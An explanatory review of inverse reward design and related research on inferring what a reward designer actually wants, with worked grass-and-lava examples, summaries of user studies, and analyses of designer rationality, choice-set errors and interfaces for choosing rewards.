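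In their main example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so she rewards quick progress and penalizes grass. Later the robot comes to a patch of lava. Her reward doesn't penalize lava, but this doesn't mean she is indifferent to it. A heavy lava penalty would not have changed the robot's behaviour in any of her tests, so nothing prompted her to include one.

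### From the proxy back to the goal

The method starts from the reward design problem, a framework from Singh and colleagues' work on rewards for limited agents. The problem consists of a true reward, a training environment, a set of proxy rewards the designer can choose from, and a model of how the agent would behave in training under each proxy. The designer tries to pick the proxy whose behaviour earns the most true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this framework to limited designers, who may know what they want but write it down wrongly.

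In the inverse problem, the program has everything except the true reward, which it must infer from the proxy. For this it needs an assumption about how designers choose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the better a proxy makes the agent behave in training, the more likely the designer is to choose it:

P(proxy | true reward) = exp(β · R(proxy)) / Z

R(proxy) is the average true return of the behaviour the proxy produces in the training environment. Z is the sum of exp(β · R) over all the proxies the designer could have chosen, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β describes how reliably the designer picks good proxies. A designer with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost always chooses the best proxy.

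Bayes' rule turns this round:

P(true reward | proxy) ∝ P(proxy | true reward) · P(true reward)

P(true reward) is the prior, the probability the program gave to that true reward before it had the proxy. The result is the posterior.

### Grass, dirt and lava

Suppose the training map offers two routes to the target, 4 steps over grass or 6 steps over dirt, and the robot loses 1 point per step. The designer can set the extra penalty for each step on grass to 2 or 0, and picks 2. The robot would lose 4 + 4 × 2 = 12 points on the grass route and 6 on the dirt route, so it takes the dirt route. With a penalty of 0, it would lose only 4 points on the grass route and would take that instead.

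The program considers three candidates for the true reward, gives each a prior of 1/3 and sets β = 1.

| Candidate true reward | True return by dirt (penalty 2) | True return by grass (penalty 0) | Chance that the designer picks 2 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grass −2, lava 0 | −6 | −12 | 0.998 | 0.47 |
| grass −2, lava −10 | −6 | −12 | 0.998 | 0.47 |
| grass 0, lava 0 | −6 | −4 | 0.119 | 0.06 |

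In the first two rows, the chance of picking 2 is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²), and in the third it is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴). Dividing each chance by the sum of all three gives the posteriors.

The choice of 2 is strong evidence that the designer minds grass. Neither route crosses lava, so the choice provides no evidence about lava, and the first two candidates stay equally likely whatever the value of β.

The dirt route has a true return of −6 under all three candidates, so the behaviour the designer obtained fits them equally well. The program can distinguish between the candidates only by using the options the designer rejected. A designer who didn't mind grass would probably have chosen the penalty of 0 and got a true return 2 points higher.

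A designer can overlook an outcome even when it appears in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a flight-booking program whose designer dislikes layovers and overnight flights. The designer penalizes price and layovers, and the program correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight over a $6 overnight flight with a layover. Because the layover penalty was enough to rule out the overnight flight, the designer forgets to penalize flying overnight, and the program later books a cheap overnight flight.

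Inverse reward design could infer from the first proxy only that the $7 flight was the best on offer, not how the designer would rank the others. A perfect designer choosing among 10 proxies can make only 10 different choices, but there are over 3.6 million ways to rank them.

### The cost of the calculation

Z is difficult to compute because each term in the sum requires planning the agent's behaviour under a different proxy. With ten weights and nine possible values for each, there are about 3.5 billion proxies. Z also differs between candidate true rewards, but a program can plan once for each proxy and reuse the results, as Mindermann and colleagues do.

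Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One draws a random sample of proxies, plans for each, and sums over the sample. They found that including the candidate true reward in the sum helped.

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

Z ≈ (sum of exp(true return) over all trajectories)^β

This method comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of a task. The program plans the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, then treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by the designer. In the grass example, the method gives the same posteriors as before, because β is 1 and each penalty leads to one of the two possible routes.

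Under this approximation, a tuned reward gives no more information about the designer's goal than a set of demonstrations in the training environment. Writing a reward may be far easier than steering a robot by hand, but the extra precision of its numbers doesn't help infer the goal.

### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of dirt, grass, lava and target squares. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They compared a robot that maximized the proxy literally with robots that used each of the two approximations, and measured how often a run entered lava.

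| Condition | What the robot could detect | What went wrong in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | a separate feature for each terrain, including lava | the proxy had never needed a sensible weight for lava |
| Reward hacking | three features from each of two sensors, which agreed in training | lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 measurements per square, with no feature for lava | a reward fitted to examples of dirt, grass and target gave lava an arbitrary value |
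| Classifier | the same measurements, sorted into dirt, grass or target | the classifier had to give lava one of the three known labels |

In the first two conditions, the robots that used inverse reward design avoided the lava far better than the robot that took its reward literally. In the reward-hacking condition, many combinations of weights on the two sensors explained the training behaviour equally well, so the robot using inverse reward design headed for squares that both sensors identified as the target.

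Results were similar with raw observations, which is more impressive because nobody had told the robot about lava. Lava squares produced measurements unlike those in training, so candidate rewards that matched on dirt, grass and the target differed on lava. The robot avoided squares where the candidate rewards differed.

The classifier condition was much harder for all the robots. When the classifier labeled a lava square as target, the robot could not tell that the square was unusual, and on a map with several lava squares, the classifier had a good chance of mislabeling at least one.

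The Lavaland experiment shows that the method can make a robot avoid unfamiliar terrain, but it is a weak test of whether the method recovers what a designer wants. The researchers simulated the designers, drawing the proxy reward at random in the first two conditions and setting it themselves in the other two. They also measured only whether the robot entered lava, so a robot that never left its starting square would have scored perfectly.

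### Planning for the worst candidate

A robot may cross lava even if it knows that lava might be harmful. Suppose the robot from the grass example reaches a new map where it can cross one square of lava on a 3-step route or take an 8-step detour over dirt. The literal proxy has no lava penalty, so a robot that follows it crosses the lava for a return of −3. A robot that averages over the posterior also crosses, because the average return of the short route is −3 − 0.47 × 10 ≈ −7.7, slightly better than the detour's −8.

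Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample candidate rewards from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose lowest return across the sample was highest. In the example, the short route's lowest return is −13, so the robot takes the detour.

Their planner usually performed better when it took the worst case separately at each step than when it picked one worst candidate reward for the whole trajectory. They think this is because the sample was small. The stepwise version can rely on different candidates to penalize lava and the other hazards, while the whole-trajectory version needs a single candidate that penalizes all of them.

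Worst-case planning also needs a zero point, because adding the same constant to a feature everywhere can change which trajectory has the best worst case, even when all trajectories are equally long. One solution is to give the starting square a value of zero under every candidate. The robot then tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree widely.

This caution can make the robot avoid things that are harmless or even valuable. In the example, it would accept a detour of up to 12 steps to avoid one lava square, although the posterior probability that lava is harmless is 53%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold if its designer had never thought of one. They expect the robot to need to ask the designer further questions, as it does in Mindermann and colleagues' work.

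### Rewards among other kinds of evidence

A reward is one of many clues to what somebody wants. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat every clue as a choice from a set of options, even if the person isn't aware of choosing. Somebody who switches a robot off, for example, could have left it running, so switching it off is evidence about what they want. To use a clue, a program needs the set of options and the robot behaviour that each one stands for.

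| What the person does | Options | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| compares two trajectories | the two trajectories | the trajectory itself |
| demonstrates the task | every possible trajectory | the trajectory itself |
| pushes a robot arm | every possible push | the planned movement, bent smoothly to include the push |
| switches the robot off | switch off or do nothing | stopping there or carrying on |
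| gives an instruction | every instruction in use | any trajectory that fits the instruction |
| rewards or punishes | reward or punish | what the robot did, or what the person had expected |
| writes a reward | every available proxy | what the agent does in training under that proxy |

As in inverse reward design, the probability of an option is then proportional to exp(β · R), where R is the average true return of the behaviour the option stands for. If the clues are independent once the true reward is fixed, the program can multiply their probabilities.

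Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot arm that must balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. They began with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. A proxy with equal weights produced the right movement in two training scenes and ruled out many of the candidates. But some of the remaining candidates produced bad movements in two new scenes, such as passing too close to the person. After the researchers added one improved trajectory and one comparison between two trajectories, all the candidates still left produced the right movement in all four scenes. The example shows that other evidence can supply information a proxy lacks, though the researchers chose the scenes and the feedback themselves.

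One experiment measured how much a program learns from demonstrations and comparisons, using 50 true rewards on small grids. Demonstrations were more informative at first, when the program knew little, and comparisons were better for refining what it had learned. However, the simulated people never made mistakes.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found that the ranking of feedback types by information depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose. Demonstrations carried the most information when the simulated people were reliable, but comparisons carried more when the people were error-prone. A person can make many different mistakes while giving a demonstration, and many of the resulting demonstrations are uninformative, whereas a program that asks for a comparison can choose two trajectories for which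 either answer is useful.

Neither experiment included proxy rewards. A designer also chooses a proxy from a very large set, so the same reasoning suggests that a careless designer's proxy may be less informative than a few well-chosen comparisons. Nobody has yet established whether a typical designer's proxy is more or less informative than those comparisons.

### Do designers do nearly as well as they can?

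Inverse reward design depends on designers choosing proxy rewards that work well in training. The Hungry-Thirsty experiment partly tests this assumption, and 83% of the submitted rewards were valid in the easiest layout. Some of those rewards failed in harder layouts, which Booth and colleagues see as support for inverse reward design.

P23's reward, which works only when the food is near, shows how the method could help. If a program took a layout with nearby food as the training environment, it would keep both P23's reward and the plain count of meals as candidates, because the agent goes to the food under both. If these were the only two candidates, a worst-case planner would send the agent to the food even when it is far away, which is what P23 was asked for. The trips earn at least 45 points under either candidate, while standing at the water earns nothing under the count of meals.

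But this works only if the program has information about which layouts P23 had in mind. The instructions covered every layout, so a program that relied on them would include the distant one in the training environment and treat standing at the water as behaviour P23 had approved.

Research on language suggests that a program might infer the context along with the goal. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) treats a speaker as a reward designer who can give instructions, which name an action, or descriptions, which state how good something is. In its simulations, instructions worked best when the speaker knew the listener's situation, and descriptions when the listener might face many situations. A listener could therefore infer how far ahead the speaker was thinking from whether the speaker gave an instruction or a description.

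*How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) tested this with 99 people. Nearly all of them used both instructions and descriptions, favouring instructions when there was only one choice to make and descriptions when there were more. A program that inferred the number of future choices along with the rewards was better at inferring the rewards than programs that assumed a fixed number. A designer's weights might also contain clues about the situations the designer considered, but probably fewer than a sentence would.

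The 17% of Hungry-Thirsty rewards that failed even in the easiest layout are a bigger problem. The model allows for small shortfalls, so a reward that made the agent miss one or two meals would still fit it. But if a reward makes the agent stand at the water, the program will infer that the designer wanted it to stand there.

The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. In the model, the more a mistake hurts performance in training, the less likely a designer is to make it. But most participants graded the four states one at a time, and those grades don't show how much a mistake would hurt performance. Two designers who grade states would also tend to make the same mistake, so a second opinion might only make the program more confident in it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats errors as independent and leave systematic errors for later work.

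Inverse reward design infers the designer's goal only from the behaviour that a proxy reward produces, and ignores the reward's values. P25's reward makes the agent drink forever when the food is far away, but it gives 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for being both. A person reading these values would guess that P25 wanted the agent to eat. A program could make the same guess, and so make better use of such rewards, if it modelled designers as people who grade states.

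*How to talk so AI will learn* gives some evidence that numbers carry information beyond the behaviour they produce. A speaker who cared only about the listener's behaviour would sometimes exaggerate how good something was, but participants regularly preferred a true description to a false one that would have led to better choices. A listener can therefore draw stronger conclusions from what people say than the reward-design model allows. Reward designers may be less truthful than these participants, since they often choose numbers to help the agent learn.

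### Trusting the designer too much

A program also needs a value for β. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from the idea that people settle for a good enough option. If we know only how far someone falls short of the best option on average, the formula gives the probabilities for their choices that assume nothing else. Each average shortfall corresponds to one value of β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

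The Hungry-Thirsty results suggest that β = 1 is too high for the grass example. At that value, a designer who minds grass picks the wrong penalty only about once in 400 attempts. If designers picked the wrong one one time in six, as participants did in the easiest layout, β would be about 0.27. The posteriors would then be 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18, and the probability that the designer doesn't mind grass would be three times higher than at β = 1. This is only an illustration, because the participants had many more than two options.

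Ghosal and colleagues note that programs often use β = 1 by default. That value has no meaning without a scale for the true reward, because doubling all the true weights has the same effect as doubling β. If each meal in Hungry-Thirsty is worth 1 point, β = 1 implies that somebody who wants meals is e⁴⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁹) times as likely to choose a given valid reward for the hardest layout as one that leads to no meals. But more than half of the participants submitted an invalid reward for that layout.

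Ghosal and colleagues found in simulations that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, and they proved results that explain why. If a person chooses perfectly, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their choice whatever β the program assumes. If the person makes a mistake, the probability that the program assigns to that choice under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows.

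The grass example shows the same asymmetry. Suppose a designer who minds grass picks 0 by mistake. A program that assumes β = 1 then assigns a 99% probability to the designer not minding grass, while one that assumes β = 0.27 assigns only 65%. When the designer correctly picks 2, the lower β does worse, but by a much smaller margin. The program assigns an 82% probability to the designer minding grass, compared with 94% for β = 1.

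A program can estimate β by asking people to give feedback for a reward it already knows. Ghosal and colleagues tried this with seven people, who gave demonstrations and answered comparisons in a grid world with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved the program's inferences from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people found easy. The Hungry-Thirsty experiment could provide similar data about reward designers, because the goal was known.

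But a single number can't describe every bias. In simulations, fitting β helped when the simulated people gave too little weight to the future, though it often did worse than a correct model of the bias. It didn't help when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about outcomes. The benefit for short-sighted people is mildly encouraging for reward design, where neglect of later rewards is the best-documented error. However, the simulated people gave demonstrations, and short-sighted demonstrations may be easier to interpret than short-sighted rewards.

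### Getting the options wrong

The inference also depends on what the designer could have chosen. Suppose the designer in the grass example had been choosing between penalties of 2 and 5. Both make the robot take the dirt route, so choosing 2 is no evidence about grass, and the probability of each of the three candidates should stay at 1/3. A program that wrongly includes 0 among the options would still lower the third candidate's probability to 0.06.

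The result is worse when a designer who minds grass considers only penalties of 0 and 0.1. Both are too small to keep the robot off the grass, and the designer picks 0.1. If the program assumes that the options were 0.1 and 2, it wrongly assigns a 99% probability to the designer not minding grass. The same kind of mistake could easily happen with the driving rewards. If designers had never considered a crash penalty in the millions but a program assumed they had, it would infer that they didn't mind crashes much.

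Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated what happens when a program infers a reward from a person's demonstrations but has the wrong list of the demonstrations the person could have given. The simulated person crossed a grid containing lava and always gave the best demonstration available. For each type of error in the list, the researchers tested 24 pairs of lists and measured how much true return was lost compared with a program that had the right list.

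| Could the person give the best demonstration? | Error in the program's list | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| yes | some real options missing | 0.04 |
| yes | extra options included | −0.04 |
| yes | both | −0.001 |
| no | extra options included | 0.23 |
| no | both | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every type of error, so the error usually made no difference to what the robot did. A negative average loss means that the wrong list helped on average. The losses of 0.04 and −0.04 are equal and opposite because swapping the two lists turns one type of error into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the losses from such errors cancel out on average if both orders are equally likely.

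The last type was about nine times as harmful as the next worst, with a loss of 24.7 in one case. It is the only type in which the person's choice can be the worst option on the program's list, as with the penalty of 0.1. The program then infers that the person wants whatever is bad about that choice.

The researchers drew most of these lists at random, but they also tested a more realistic bias. They supposed that people consider only routes that end at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests an ending, while the program assumes they also consider staying away from it. On one map, every route to the goal crossed lava, and the program's mistake caused a loss of 0.67.

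Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the program a longer list when in doubt, since the worst type of error can occur only when the program misses some of the person's real options. That is reasonable as a general policy, but it wouldn't help in the grass example. If the program adds 0 to its list, it is still 99% sure that the designer doesn't mind grass, because 0 and 0.1 lead to the same route. A longer list also requires more planning. For reward design, it may be better to record which rewards the designer actually tried. A notebook like the one in the Hungry-Thirsty study could do this automatically.

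### How many bits would a safe reward need?

Even perfect inference can't recover more information about the designer's goal than the designer's choice of reward contains. Information theory measures information in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. In the grass example, the choice of penalty provides 0.68 bits on average about which candidate is true. It couldn't provide more than 1 bit, because there were only two penalties to choose from. Booth and colleagues used 5,196 four-number rewards in their computer experiments, so a choice among those can provide at most 12.3 bits.

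Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how many bits a fixed reward must carry before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. Under their assumptions, the minimum is

D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face and taken for the most attainable outcome. D depends on two levels of true reward. V is the lowest level that counts as safe, and q is roughly the level an agent would reach by maximizing an arbitrary reward:

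D = V · log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))

D is large when safe outcomes are rare and the designer has to single one out. Dividing by p makes the requirement larger still, because the outcome the designer singles out may be unattainable. The reward then has to identify a second safe outcome, a third, and so on, until one is attainable.

For example, if V = 0.5 and q = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the reward needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. That is far more than a handful of weights can hold, but small for a modern dataset. For an agent that maintains a company's software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the reward might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

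These figures depend heavily on the assumption that outcomes have independent true rewards, so that knowing one doesn't help predict any other. A linear reward is close to the opposite, since a single grass penalty applies to every route over grass. The researchers extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that share the same reward, and argue that p could be just as small for a group as for a single outcome. That holds if the members of a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. But if the groups are broad enough that an agent can nearly always reach some member of a safe one, p is close to 1 and the requirement falls to about D.

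Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result about agents with limited power to optimize. The agent in their result starts from a default policy that uses no information about the goal or the environment, and is penalized for moving away from it. If the penalty is strong enough, and some of the default policies that seem equally good beforehand turn out better than others, even a tiny amount of information about the true reward is enough to improve on the default. Like a robot that stays near its starting square when the candidate rewards disagree, this agent gains safety by giving up some of what a bolder agent could achieve with a better reward.

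## Does changing how people are asked for a reward improve the answer?

Inverse reward design takes a finished reward and infers what the designer might have wanted. Researchers have also tried changing what they ask the designer. Designers usually look for a single set of weights that works in every test situation. A program could instead ask about one situation at a time, pick situations where the current reward is likely to fail, or let the designer choose among a few ready-made rewards. Studies with people support asking about one situation at a time and, more weakly, letting a program pick the situations. The evidence for offering ready-made rewards comes mainly from simulated designers.

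### One situation at a time

Designers who tune one reward for several environments often fix the behaviour in one environment and break it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each environment, and a program then combines those rewards.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step, and the designer sets an extra penalty g for each step on grass. On one map, the robot can take 4 steps over grass or 6 over dirt, and the designer wants it to take the dirt route. This requires 4(1 + g) > 6, so g must be above 0.5. On another map, the robot can take 3 steps over grass or 9 over dirt, and the designer wants it to take the grass route. This requires 3(1 + g) < 9, so g must be below 2.

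A designer who considers the maps one at a time might choose a penalty of 5 for the first and 0 for the second. Each penalty produces the wrong behaviour on the other map, and their average, 2.5, fails on the second. But together the two choices show that the designer prefers dirt on the first map and grass on the second, and only penalties between 0.5 and 2 fit both preferences.

The program reaches this conclusion by applying the designer model from inverse reward design once per environment:

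P(true reward | all proxies) ∝ P(true reward) × P(proxy₁ | true reward, environment₁) × P(proxy₂ | true reward, environment₂) × ...

Multiplying the terms assumes that the designer's mistakes in different environments are independent. The robot then plans with the average of the posterior. In the example, the average penalty is 1.25 if the designer is reliable and the program initially treats all penalties from 0 to 5 as equally likely. That penalty works on both maps, although the designer never suggested it.

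### Two studies with a hidden reward

Ratner and colleagues tested the method on 30 people recruited online, who used sliders to set weights for a robot crossing a grid with several types of terrain. Each participant worked on the same five maps twice, first one at a time and then all together. The researchers kept the true reward hidden, but showed participants the best route under it and asked for a reward that would produce that route. They then measured the regret on 100 new maps.

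In another study, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm, one each for the distance from the arm's tip to a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table.

Across the two studies, designing separately took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret. Participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. All three differences were statistically significant in both studies.

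In the grid study, participants always did the separate condition first. They had already worked on the same maps when they reached the joint condition, so practice should have helped them there. The order therefore probably doesn't explain the advantage of separate design, unless participants got tired. The robot-arm study varied the order, and its results also favoured separate design.

The basic comparison is also uneven because the robot took the joint reward literally but used an inferred average of the separate rewards. Ratner and colleagues therefore applied the same kind of inference to the joint rewards. This reduced the joint rewards' regret in the grid study, but separate design still did significantly better in both studies.

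The remaining gap probably arose because participants got more routes wrong when they had to handle all the maps at once. The inference uses only the behaviour that a reward produces on each map, so someone whose joint reward gave the right route on all five maps would provide the same evidence as someone who got the five maps right separately.

The main limitation is that participants copied a route instead of deciding what they wanted. This made it possible to measure regret, but it also guaranteed that one set of weights could suit every map, since a single reward had generated all the routes. A designer following their own judgement might be more cautious when the arm passes close to someone's head, to a degree no single set of weights can express. Tuning on all the maps at once would expose this conflict, while the combined posterior might settle on a compromise the designer never examined.

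### When separate design stops helping

Ratner and colleagues ran three more grid studies, with 80 people in each, to find out when separate design helps. On average, it took 25.7% less time and led to 43.6% less regret, but the advantage varied.

| What they varied | Where separate design helped |
|---|---|
| how many of the 5 terrains each map contained | it did better with 3 or 4 terrains, and about equally well with 2 or 5 |
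| number of maps (3, 5, 7 or 9) | regret was lower and ease of use higher overall, but the time saving was clear only with 5 maps |
| how many different rewards gave the right route on each map | regret fell clearly when many rewards worked, but the improvement was smaller and not significant when few did |

If every map contains all five terrains, the designer has to consider every weight each time, so splitting up the task saves little. With only two terrains per map, the trade-offs are simple enough to handle together. The evidence for this pattern is strongest for ease of use. The differences in time and regret were significant in planned comparisons, but not after the strictest correction for multiple comparisons.

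People took longer on maps where few rewards worked, but their answers led to lower regret. A correct answer on such a map rules out more of the alternatives. The first map in the grass example is easier, but it shows only that the penalty is above 0.5, so a program given no other map would still be very uncertain.

Designing a reward separately for each layout might not have helped much in Hungry-Thirsty, because all four combinations of hunger and thirst can occur in every layout, just as all five terrains appeared in some of the maps. The distant layout was also difficult on its own, and participant P23 would still have had to notice that the agent could collect reward by standing at the water.

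### Situations chosen to expose errors

Real robots may face far more situations than a designer can check, and Ratner and colleagues did not settle how to choose which ones to check. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) proposes having a program choose. After each answer from the designer, the program updates its probabilities for the true reward and picks the environment where the next answer should most reduce uncertainty about that reward. The designer then either revises the reward to work in all the environments so far or writes one for the new environment alone.

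The program measures uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one candidate is certain and largest when all are equally likely:

H = −(p₁ · log₂ p₁ + p₂ · log₂ p₂ + ...)

The expected information gain from an environment is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the designer's answer.

In the earlier example with grass, dirt and lava, the posterior probability was 0.47 that only grass is bad, 0.47 that grass and lava are both bad, and 0.06 that neither is. The entropy of this distribution is 1.26 bits. If the designer answers reliably, three possible maps for the next question compare as follows.

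| Next map | What the answer would settle | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| dirt only | nothing | 0 bits |
| another choice between grass and dirt | whether grass is bad | 0.31 bits |
| a short route over lava or a long detour over dirt | whether lava is bad | 1.00 bits |

The program would show the designer the lava map, and the designer could decide during development how the robot should treat lava. A cautious robot with the same uncertainty would avoid lava for as long as it was in use. The program can raise the question only if somebody has included lava among the possible maps. He and Dragan note that their method works best when the development environments cover everything the robot will meet. If a new environment calls for a feature that the reward lacks, the designer can add it, and the program reinterprets all the earlier answers.

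They tested the method on a simplified motorway, where a car had to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six features, including speed, control effort and closeness to other cars. There were about 274,000 possible starting arrangements. The program compared 64 of these at a time, using 500 candidate rewards, and looked only one question ahead. Each choice took about four minutes.

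He and Dragan first simulated designers with a known true reward. Choosing environments by information gain led to lower regret than choosing them at random or choosing the ones where cars and cones were closest. The program assumed β = 1, although the simulated designers had a β of 0.1 or less, so the method still worked when the program overestimated the designers' reliability. However, the simulated designers' mistakes followed the program's formula, whereas people who grade states make systematic mistakes. Some of the useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road where the current reward made the car crash.

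### Fourteen robotics experts

He and Dragan then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution and asked them to design rewards for the driving they personally preferred. The experts did four rounds with each way of choosing environments. There was no true reward to compare their answers with, so the researchers counted how often the resulting cars broke seven rules, which covered speeding, driving too slowly, uncomfortable manoeuvres, hitting a car, hitting an obstacle, leaving the road and entering the wrong lane.

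Rewards designed with the information-gain method led to the fewest violations in new environments. The experts also rated the driving their current rewards produced in each proposed situation. They rated it worse in the situations proposed by the information-gain method than in those proposed by the method that chose crowded scenes.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. He and Dragan plotted the violation counts without reporting a significance test, and they compared their program with only two simple selection rules. Designers normally choose their own test situations, but none of the experts did, so the study can't show whether the program does better than an experienced engineer.

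In several of the situations the experts rated worst, the car broke no rule, even though in three of them it narrowly avoided a collision. The rules also didn't count tailgating as a violation, and they would penalize hard braking even when there was an accident ahead. A lower violation count is therefore only a rough sign that a reward is closer to what the experts wanted.

He and Dragan use the near misses to argue against the common industry practice of finding test situations by searching for broken rules. Such a search would not have found these cases, but their program found them without having the rules. The same examples show why the experiment was hard to score. Nobody had written down the preferences of He and Dragan's experts, whereas Ratner's participants copied a known target, so the researchers could measure their errors.

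### Choosing among candidate rewards

In Mindermann and colleagues' method, active inverse reward design, the designer can choose from a few candidate rewards instead of writing one. In their flight-booking example, the program offers the designer who forgot about overnight flights two rewards that both ignore layovers. One would book a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither would book the $7 flight that the designer likes best, but the designer prefers the $8 flight to the $6 one. The program learns from this choice that avoiding an overnight flight is worth some extra money.

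The program chooses questions by expected information gain, which it calculates from the designer's possible answers:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | true reward)

The first term is large when the program can't predict the answer, and the subtracted term is large when the designer would be unsure even with a definite goal. A question the designer would answer at random therefore has no value, even though the program can't predict the answer. To keep the search manageable, the program builds each list of options by repeatedly adding the candidate that raises the gain most.

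It can also fix most of the weights and ask the designer to set one or a few, for instance with a slider. The fixed weights can be deliberately wrong, which makes the designer consider behaviour that would never come up while tuning a good reward.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on simulated flight choices and a navigation task, each with 20 features. After as few as five questions, choosing from even randomly selected small sets of candidate rewards led to better results in new environments than repeatedly choosing from the full set. Large sets did better at first because people's choices from them quickly revealed the best behaviour in the training environment. Selecting questions by information gain improved the results further, and tuning one weight at a time was already effective.

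The method could also learn a complicated true reward, in which features interacted, when its questions involved only simple linear rewards. But when the candidates for the true reward were also limited to linear ones, it assigned high probability to a wrong answer. Choosing the questions well doesn't prevent this error.

All the answers came from simulated designers, who chose according to the formula that the program assumed, with the same β of 0.5. The simulation also assumed that designers were no less accurate when they had more options. Mindermann and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and leave studies with people to later work.

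There is some reason to expect people to choose well between rewards, since Rani and colleagues' participants were much better at recognizing what a reward leads to than at writing one. But people using Mindermann's active inverse reward design may have to choose between two bad outcomes that differ in many ways. They could inspect the behaviour each candidate reward produced, whereas Muslimani and colleagues' practitioners, in the basic condition, chose between rewards after seeing only the reward functions.

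### Sliders, palettes and maps of behaviour

The controls that people use to set weights might also affect the result. Shaikh and Goodrich (2017), in *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette*, gave 24 people, nearly all of them students, written commands for a robot that had to reach its goal quickly, stealthily or safely, or with some mix of these aims. For each map, a program had calculated a set of routes that were efficient in the sense that none could improve on one aim without doing worse on another. Participants used four interfaces:

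- a palette, on which they mixed a colour for each aim
- three linked sliders, which always added up to 100
- a triangle, on which each point stood for a different mix
- a map, on which they drew their own route through a series of points

The program highlighted the route closest to the chosen mix, except in the last interface, where participants drew the route themselves. People did about equally well with the palette and the sliders, and liked the palette slightly better. The triangle was as accurate but took longer and felt more demanding. Drawing a route was the slowest and least accurate method.

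Participants scored at least 90% for accuracy with all three mixing interfaces, but the measure can give a high score to a poor match. It compared the proportions of the participant's mix with those of the intended mix, using the cosine of the angle between them. If the command was for equal parts speed and safety, and no stealth, a participant who left the initial equal mix of all three unchanged would score 82%. The commands also stated which aims mattered, so participants didn't have to work out a trade-off themselves.

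A mix chosen on one map may not carry over to another. Shaikh and Goodrich rescaled each aim so that the worst available route scored 0 and the best scored 1. If the worst route on a new map is much longer, the same slider setting represents a different exchange rate between distance and safety. Decision analysts found the same range problem with importance weights. It does no harm when an operator chooses a single route, but it would matter if a designer reused the numbers as reward weights.

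*Interactive Reward Tuning* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lets designers start from behaviour instead of weights. Its interface shows many behaviours as points on a chart, with similar ones close together. In one example, a designer who wants a simulated walker to do the splits inspects a group of points and finds that those walkers keep their bodies straight and fall over. The interface shows that their rewards put too much weight on straight legs and an upright torso, so the designer moves on to another group.

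In simulations, this method scored 0.97 out of 1 after an average of 15 questions, compared with 0.90 for choosing between pairs. Under another model of how users make mistakes, the scores were 0.95 and 0.93. However, the simulated users searched 200 random points on a plane rather than robot behaviour, and they could estimate the average quality of a whole group. A study with people would mainly have to test whether they can do that from a few videos.

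An interface can be easy to use without producing the right weights. In *MyoInteract* (2026), 12 people, 8 of them new to reinforcement learning, used sliders and other controls to set up movement tasks for a simulated person. They generally found this easy, but most of their suggestions were about changing the reward weights, for example to make the movement less jittery or more natural.

### Recent studies that ask about behaviour

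In later user studies, people compare behaviours in carefully chosen situations and never set a weight. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) samples several rewards that fit a person's answers so far and works out how a robot would behave under each. It also alters the environment, for instance by changing a road from grass to gravel, to find a pair of behaviours whose comparison would be especially informative.

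In their study, 25 people each made six comparisons per task with each of three methods. The table gives the median correlation between the inferred reward and the true reward, which the researchers had defined.

| Task | CRED | Random behaviour in random environments | Behaviour based on the program's average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| carrying an object over a table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| delivering food through streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

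CRED's advantage was statistically significant except against random behaviour in the table task. Participants also found its comparisons easier and less tiring. The result supports He and Dragan's idea of choosing environments for how informative they are, and here the researchers had a true reward to check against. But the study changed both the environments and how behaviour was generated, so its results with people don't show how much each change contributed. In simulations, removing either change made the method less accurate or slower to learn.

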